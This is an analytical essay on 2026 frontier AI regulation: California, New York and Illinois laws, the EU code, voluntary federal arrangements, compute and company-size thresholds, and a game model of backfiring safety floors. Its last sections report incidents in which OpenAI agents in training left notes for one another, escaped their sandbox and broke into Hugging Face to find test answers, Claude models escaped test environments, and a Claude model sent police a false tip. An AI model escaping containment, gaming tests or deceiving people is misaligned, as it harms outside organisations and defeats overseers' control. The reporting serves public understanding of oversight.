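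The order may not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It builds on existing testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to pre-release testing with a federal AI standards centre, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*).

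Officials presented the resulting framework to the companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it from sources who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out models with published weights. During the review, the company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, which no state law does.

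Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says more mildly that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. Thierer's label overstates the legal position, because a developer that skips the review breaks no law. But a company that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much pressure there is.

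Some reports call the accord of 29 September voluntary, while others call it mandatory. Under the first of its four commitments, each company's internal controls should monitor models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and should prevent them from hacking into other systems (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

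The confusion grew on 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for safety measures. According to the White House wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day. HeadTopics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, concludes that the measures are now "mandated", but the White House's wording does not support this. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still calls the accord nonbinding.

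The dates make a broken promise easier to spot, but their order is odd because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check.

Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a large developer writes the accord's commitments into its published framework, California can fine it for breaking them. A company that falsely claims to have kept them might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their products.

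Incident reporting to the federal government is still mostly a plan. In September, no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. On 4 October Trump created the task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

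The task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory when Clayton spoke on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Yet he spoke as if duties already existed, saying Americans want to know that "we're requiring frontier labs" to address harms. He also described telling Anthropic to help repair the damage after its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. That demand responded to one incident and did not set out what every company must report and when.

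One binding federal rule, written for investors, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule now covers Anthropic, as well as Meta and Google's parent company.

### Describing a practice and reaching a standard

| Rule | Who it covers | Safety duties | Information security duties | Who checks | Start |
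|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (binding) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights, then do it | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (binding once in force) | Same thresholds | As in California, with more detail and faster reporting | As in California, "in detail" | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
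| Illinois SB 315 (binding once in force) | Developers above a computing threshold; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, with faster reporting | Address the security of unreleased weights in the framework | Independent auditor each year; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (act binding, code optional) | Developers above 10^25 operations with a model deployed in the EU | Assess and manage four kinds of risk; use outside evaluators; report incidents | Set and meet a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders | European AI Office | Code August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
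| June executive order (voluntary) | Models that reach a classified cyber threshold | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | None for developers; government access carries security conditions | NSA and other federal agencies | Framework presented August 2026 |
| September accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Internal controls and several layers of review | No commitment on theft of weights | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

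The information security column contains only one real standard. In California, a developer's framework must describe its approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's law uses the same words, and Illinois's has a similar item. None of the three laws specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop.

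Developers must follow their frameworks, but how much this constrains them depends on what they wrote. One company might promise that no more than 50 employees can reach its weights, while another writes only that it follows industry practice. Both have described their practices. If a fifty-first employee gains access, the first company has broken its framework and risks a fine, but the second could give access to 500 people and still comply. A law of this kind can therefore reward vague promises, although New York's requirement for detail should make the second company's description harder to defend.

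Outsiders will also struggle to compare the descriptions, because developers may redact whatever they need to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. This is sensible, since a full account of a company's defences would help a thief, but it most weakens public scrutiny of security, where the law relies on that scrutiny most. The state clauses also cover only weights and do not mention training methods or other research secrets.

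The European code comes closer to requiring a result. Each signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop and have security good enough to stop them. The list must at least cover insiders, including the model itself, and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A company must also consider other attackers it can expect, but no fixed minimum requires it to withstand a foreign intelligence service, so a company worried mainly about theft by China is still left to judge the hardest part of the standard for itself.

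On safety, too, state law requires a developer to explain how it sets its danger thresholds but doesn't set any for it. The California Legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings. It wrote that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but reported inconsistently, and that the law was meant to create more transparency. Safety would still depend partly on developers "taking due care".

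There is a reasonable case for starting with public descriptions of companies' safety practices. A technical standard set in 2025 might have been obsolete by 2026, and the descriptions can show legislators which practices should be compulsory. But until some practices become compulsory, the law mostly holds each company to the level of safety it chose for itself.

### One incident under several regimes

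Two hypothetical incidents show how the regimes fit together. In the first, a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is hurt. The European code requires a report within five days. California and New York require none, because their definitions cover the theft of weights only when it "results in death or bodily injury". (The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 use a wider definition, which includes damage to property.) Illinois also counts only certain cases of unauthorised access. A listed company might have to tell investors, but only if it judged the theft material.

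Under the state laws, developers must therefore describe how they prevent theft, but the state may not learn that a theft has happened. This is a serious omission for information security, because a stolen model could cause harm months after the theft, when a warning would come too late to help.

In the second incident, a model escapes its developer's control and someone dies. The developer must report this within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, within ten days under the European code, and within fifteen days in California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The European code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

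These differences are inconvenient, but the rules do not conflict. A company can meet every deadline by working to the earliest one, and it can use much of the same evidence in each report. The state laws also share most of their definitions. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's law.

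A true conflict would arise if one government prohibited what another required. SB 53 makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could limit what a company tells California.

California and New York have also prepared for a federal reporting system. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law. So even if Clayton's task force produced only guidance, a state could make that guidance enforceable against any company that opted into it.

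### Should federal law override state law?

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI rules with a single national policy. In December 2025 the president signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for conditions on some federal broadband money and for a proposal to Congress that would override state laws (FedScoop, *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*). It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

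An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs a court ruling that strikes it down, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with it, or an act of Congress. By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and members of both parties had circulated a draft bill to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Colorado law concerns discrimination by algorithms, so the case is only indirect evidence about whether SB 53 will survive.

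The December order singles out state laws that violate the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, by compelling companies to disclose information. A First Amendment challenge fits the frontier laws unusually well because they consist largely of disclosure requirements. A law that required a certain level of security would probably be less exposed to such a challenge, since it would regulate what a company does more than what it publishes. The laws that require the least of developers may therefore be more open to this challenge.

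The practical argument for overriding the states is that developers can't cope with dozens of different regimes. Trump said companies could forget about building in the United States if they needed 50 separate approvals. The frontier laws don't fit this description. Only three states have passed comprehensive ones, and none requires a company to get approval for a model, although New York and Illinois require large developers to register. Skadden still sees an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

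The second view fits the texts better for now. A patchwork would become a greater concern if New York's regulator wrote demanding rules of its own, or if more states added conflicting requirements.

A single federal law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced. In June, OpenAI argued for a federal law that would require testing before release and independent audits. The Decoder points out that such a law would favour large companies that can afford to comply. The effect of overriding state laws therefore depends on what replaces them. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws before a federal replacement existed, American developers would have no binding domestic safety rules written specifically for frontier AI, and the European rules would be the main ones left.

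## Which developers and models must a rule cover?

The state laws and the EU's AI Act assign safety duties mainly according to how many arithmetic operations are used to train a model. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, roughly what 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform in four months at 40% of their top speed. The same chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about twelve days.

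Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold, which most of the bill's supporters saw as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

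The heavier state duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups from duties they could hardly meet. But a model can be dangerous even if it earns no revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and would have to give California only a short report on each new model and reports of incidents.

### A frontier model below the line

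On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). The figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, according to a social media clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts that stage, so a narrower definition does not explain the low numbers.

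Anthropic is still covered, because a single model above the line is enough. Kaplan wrote that most models fell below it, which implies that a few exceeded it, and Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in one quarter is far above the revenue threshold. The company must therefore publish a framework, describe its compliance honestly and respect whistleblower protections.

The duties tied to a particular model are narrower. SB 53 requires the framework to cover only the company's "frontier models", defined as those above the law's compute threshold. The same definition governs the report at release, the summaries of risk from internal use and the reports of critical incidents. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would require none of these documents, even if it advanced the frontier. The clause on securing unreleased weights is part of the framework requirement, so a company could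 probably leave that model's weights out of its framework too. Anthropic can choose to apply its framework to smaller models, but whether California could fine it for breaking a promise about one of them is untested.

The table applies the thresholds to made-up developers. The European column assumes that the developer sells the new model in the EU.

| Developer | Operations used for its new model | California's duties for that model | EU duties for that model |
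|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $5 billion; an older model used 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | None, though the older model still needs a framework | All |
| Earns $5 billion; never passed 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | None | All |
| Earns $100 million | 3 × 10^26 | Short report; incident reports | All |
| Earns $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | All | All |
| Earns $5 billion; never passed 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | None | Only basic ones, such as technical documentation, unless the European Commission designates the model |

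The second row is the most worrying, because a company could compete at the frontier without legally being a frontier developer. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described the bill's targets as the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". Kaplan's figures show that a model can now be powerful without being expensive, although it was reasonable to treat the two as the same in 2025.

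Europe's lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as covered if its capabilities match those of models above it. SB 53 gives no official that power. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

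Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, an ability that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 in two years, and models with that ability will then start to fall below the European threshold too.

### Too many companies or too few

By contrast, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a draft federal bill by Anthropic would cover too many developers. The bill would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts this threshold about 100 times below the leading models and expects the costs to give better-funded laboratories an edge. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond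 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks gave the factor of 100, weakens that part of the argument, because a frontier model just under 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks's argument about the future is stronger, since computing gets cheaper and more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations. The rule could then cover a start-up with an ordinary model and plenty of cheap chips, but not a more efficient company with a far more capable model.

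A test of company size can exempt start-ups from a rule. The policy framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps those conditions, it won't cover most Silicon Valley companies. It would also miss an efficient frontier model that falls below the threshold for "very large".

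### Why a better measure of the model is hard to find

Counting operations will also get harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data or run failed experiments. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. If a model above the threshold discovers a design that needs less computing, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold, it is unclear whether the rule should cover the successor. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold has reason to prefer whichever answer keeps it below.

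A model's abilities also depend on more than its training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performed better when it had more time to think about a question, and that thinking happens after training. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one, but a threshold applied to each model separately would not cover them.

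Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as another measure for setting shared limits. It shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. As a test of which models a rule covers, it would have the same fault as a compute threshold. In the figures that IT之家 takes from Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on an index of general ability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have included GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers train on different data and divide text into different units, which makes their scores hard to compare.

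A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, even though the public relies on them to do so. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, especially halfway through training. The June executive order avoids part of the problem by having the NSA decide which models are capable enough to be covered, but participation is voluntary for developers.

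### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define a rule's coverage by company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. That group changes slowly, and a legislator with no technical training can keep track of who is in it. Ball joined the White House after writing the paper and now works at OpenAI.

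The duties would then cover all the company's risky activities. The company might have to report regularly on new abilities in any model it was training, storing or running, and to report major decisions between those reports. The rule would not need to define a "new model", and it would cover the Claude model at 8 × 10^25 operations because it would cover Anthropic.

Company-wide duties can also address risks that don't come from a single model. A developer may guard a research secret badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but using them together would be dangerous. They compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a change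 in a bank's practices can quickly make a safe product risky. Medicines, by contrast, don't usually change after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them product by product.

Spending seems a better test than revenue because it is a stronger indicator of how close a company is to the frontier. A spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, but it would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. Kaplan's figures make such a company easier to imagine than it was in 2025, although a training run is only part of what a laboratory spends.

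One objection is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue. The answer is convincing for American companies but less so for foreign ones, because an American regulator may be unable to inspect their accounts.

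Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by another objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small or too numerous for this kind of rule. They admit that they don't have a very good answer. They think limits on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

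If meeting either trigger were enough, each would cover developers that the other misses. A law that applied to any company spending more than $1 billion, and also to anyone who trained a model above a compute threshold, would cover both the efficient leader and the unusual newcomer. The heavier state duties apply only when a company meets both triggers, which keeps the number of regulated firms small but exempts a model if either trigger is not met. A rule could also apply to an activity. In November a panel advising California's governor recommended making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That duty could apply regardless of the resulting model's size.

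### Firms that adapt someone else's model

Many products come from firms that adapt a general model for a purpose such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a rule on these firms alone can make the product less safe, even though they know how people will use it.

In the simplest version of the model, an upstream developer first brings a technology to some level of safety, and an adapter can then make it safer. Safety earns revenue because customers value it, and the two firms have already agreed how to split that revenue. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

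Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, the two firms split that revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each firm then earns 2 per unit of final safety. Without a rule, each firm adds 1 unit, the point at which the cost of a little more safety equals its share of the extra revenue. Final safety is 2, so each firm earns 4 and spends 1, for a payoff of 3.

If a regulator now requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6, safety falls from 2 to 1.6. The upstream developer can invest nothing, because it knows that the adapter must make up the whole 1.6. The upstream developer then receives 3.2 and pays nothing, which beats its earlier 3. The adapter receives 3.2 and pays 1.6², or 2.56. It keeps only 0.64, but that is better than abandoning the product.

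| Rule | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Adapter payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Adapter must reach 2.2 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Upstream developer must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Upstream must reach 1.2 and the final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

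In this example, the rule backfires only when the floor is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the upstream developer would lose more revenue by cutting safety than it would save. Above 2, the final product must be safer than before, though the adapter gives up all its profit to make it so. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the adapter backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors narrows as the adapter's share grows.

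Floors on both firms do better. With a floor of 1.2 for the upstream developer and 2.4 for the final product, safety rises by a fifth and each firm's payoff rises from 3 to 3.36. Each firm wants the other to invest more, but without a rule the adapter would break any deal to do so once the upstream developer had invested its share. The rule commits both firms, as the common cap does in a race between rivals.

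The game has only one upstream developer, so an adapter that pays for all the safety work can't switch to another. With three leading developers, it could switch to one that invests more in safety, and the fear of losing customers might stop an upstream developer from cutting its safety investment to zero. The game can't be used to estimate how strong that fear would be.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also assumes one upstream provider but adds several competing firms downstream, and finds that regulation does not backfire. A minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies upstream or downstream, although a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of downstream competition and detailed bargaining. Timing may also contribute.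 In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing in safety, so firms that expect to pay for the missing safety can demand a lower price. In the earlier model, the split is already fixed by then.

Some rules on adapters may therefore backfire, so regulators should design them to avoid this. Both theoretical models support a minimum safety standard for the upstream provider, which may otherwise invest too little. They are less informative about catastrophes. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers smaller errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and the firms in Laufer and colleagues' game care about safety only as far as it is profitable. The risk of backfiring is a further reason to worry about models just below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. For example, a hospital's supplier might have to meet a medical safety rule while the developer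 of the underlying model has no safety duties.

### Developers outside the rule

A rule that covered every leading developer would still leave the followers uncovered. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. How much an uncovered follower weakens a rule depends on the danger. If the worst risk comes from the first system to reach some new level of ability, binding the leaders provides most of the protection. If it comes from misuse, a criminal needs only a model that is good enough, so a rule on the leaders postpones the danger by about half a year. That delay is valuable if defenders use it, for instance to repair software flaws that the leaders' models have found. An uncovered developer may also be level with the leaders. In the made-up race with five equal firms,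 leaving one outside the common cap raised the risk from 10% to 22%.

Models with published weights are the hardest case because, after publication, nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. SB 53 gives developers above its thresholds the same duties whether or not they publish their weights.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, shows how politically difficult it is to decide whom a rule covers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, discusses a version that would apply full licensing only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Critics still attacked the bill as a threat to open models, because the regulator could later move the thresholds. Thezvi replies that no bill can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right, but the critics have identified a real tension. A regulator needs the power to move the thresholds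 so that the rule keeps up with the technology, but that power leaves small developers unsure whether they will stay exempt.

### When development moves and when market access binds

Rules on leading developers will shift development elsewhere if complying costs more than the regulated market is worth and someone outside that market can do the same work. Current American rules cost far less than that, and no company is likely to leave California to avoid publishing a framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* interprets their endorsements as a sign that neither expects compliance to be burdensome.

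A long mandatory delay before release, or a cap on computing, would give companies a stronger reason to leave California, but they would find it hard to leave quickly. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that they could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that California's laws can, with some limits, apply to companies that do business there. He is campaigning for much stronger rules in the state, but both points are plausible. Moving is more realistic over several years, and a company could begin by doing its next training run elsewhere.

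Customers and research could also shift to China without anyone moving. ChinaTalk expects less of this than many people fear, because Chinese developers rely on American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from theft. Without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about seven months further than they are now. If American companies held each new model for six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from. If all their progress depended on released models, they would be delayed by the full six months and the gap would not close. If none of it did, they would almost catch up with the models American companies sell, though not with those the companies use internally. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American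 lead, while limits on computing would reduce it. Both conclusions are weaker if the delayed models are easy to steal.

A government can regulate foreign developers directly by setting conditions on access to its market. The EU's duties apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. A developer that made $1 billion a year in profit from European customers would accept up to that much in annual compliance costs before leaving, and more if it hoped to grow there. The pressure is strongest on companies that sell access to a model on their own servers, because a regulator can see the service and order the company to stop offering it.

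A rule enforced through the threat of lost sales is weak against developers with no sales to lose, such as a state laboratory, a company that uses its best model only internally, or one that gives its weights away. It cannot reach secret projects at all, and these become easier as training takes less computing. In a post, backslashN calls Kaplan's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, is less sure. He guesses that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 operations, and that matching them with the newest methods would still take at least that many.

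For downloadable models, a regulator can impose duties on businesses within its reach, such as cloud companies that host a model and firms that build products on it. The backfiring effect should not arise in this case, because it depends on an upstream developer that shares the revenue, and a developer that gives its model away has no share to protect. But these duties do not cover someone who downloads the weights and runs them on private machines, as anyone planning an attack has good reason to do.

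## Have the rules changed behaviour or prevented incidents?

The evidence on developers that the rules cover spans only a short period, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's code until August. In that period, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems or misused their websites in two series of incidents.

### Practices that came before the law

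The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when SB 53 took effect, so the existence of a framework reveals little about the law's effect. Some risk reports were also voluntary. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether Anthropic's released models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and described the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. METR published an independent review. California's governor had signed SB 53 a month before the report, so Anthropic may have had the law in mind too, but the law requires much less than the report provides.

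In April 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a similar report on a new model. It withheld some passages on the model's risks from the public but gave its technical staff the full text. Anthropic also promised to show the full text to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. SB 53 does not require such a review, so Anthropic's conduct here cannot show what the law achieves.

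SB 53 also did not stop developers from dropping safety practices. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was one of four developers that had weakened or abandoned their red lines.

To measure the law's effect, a researcher would compare covered developers before and after January 2026 with similar developers the law doesn't cover. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on their safety practices regardless of why the companies adopted them, so its grades don't measure the law's effect.

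Companies with weaker habits would be a better test, and the EU provides limited evidence about some. On 29 August 2026 the European AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These duties concern copyright and transparency, and we can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many companies did comply. Still, the requests suggest that many companies don't meet a duty until somebody enforces it.

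### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. The framework's wording was open to dispute, but the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose and change their own plans, and mainly forbids breaking those plans or lying about them. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

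Under SB 53, the complaint concerns an offence that carries fines, whereas a year earlier it would have concerned only a broken promise. But ambiguous wording gives a developer a good defence, and developers would learn how strictly California interprets such wording only from a ruling.

### Two months of warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the summer's most serious breach back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity before the end of May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the software and resumed its tests. Within days the agents found another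 way out, and on 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face was also the first to go public, on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company realised on 20 July that it was responsible. It disclosed this on 21 July, one day after finding out and eight weeks after the first forbidden internet access. The detailed findings and reports by outside researchers followed on 26 August, and Forlini (2026) summarises them in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

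Even then the account was incomplete. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found that the agents had taken over two accounts on Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. There is no evidence that this attempt succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than OpenAI's report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

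OpenAI already had software that might have prevented the breach. The software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI ran it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since tuned its monitors with hindsight. The test environment also lacked the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, which in another experiment after the breach cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

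OpenAI has since required this monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

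### Anthropic's two rounds of disclosure

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered an outside organisation's systems. The cases were found in a review of test records and are described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then built software that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also searched recent tests of unreleased models for further escapes and found some badly configured test environments, but no further harm to outside systems.

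A search of that kind would have missed the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model, which was already on the market, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, with live internet access by design. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model used the police form there to say that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

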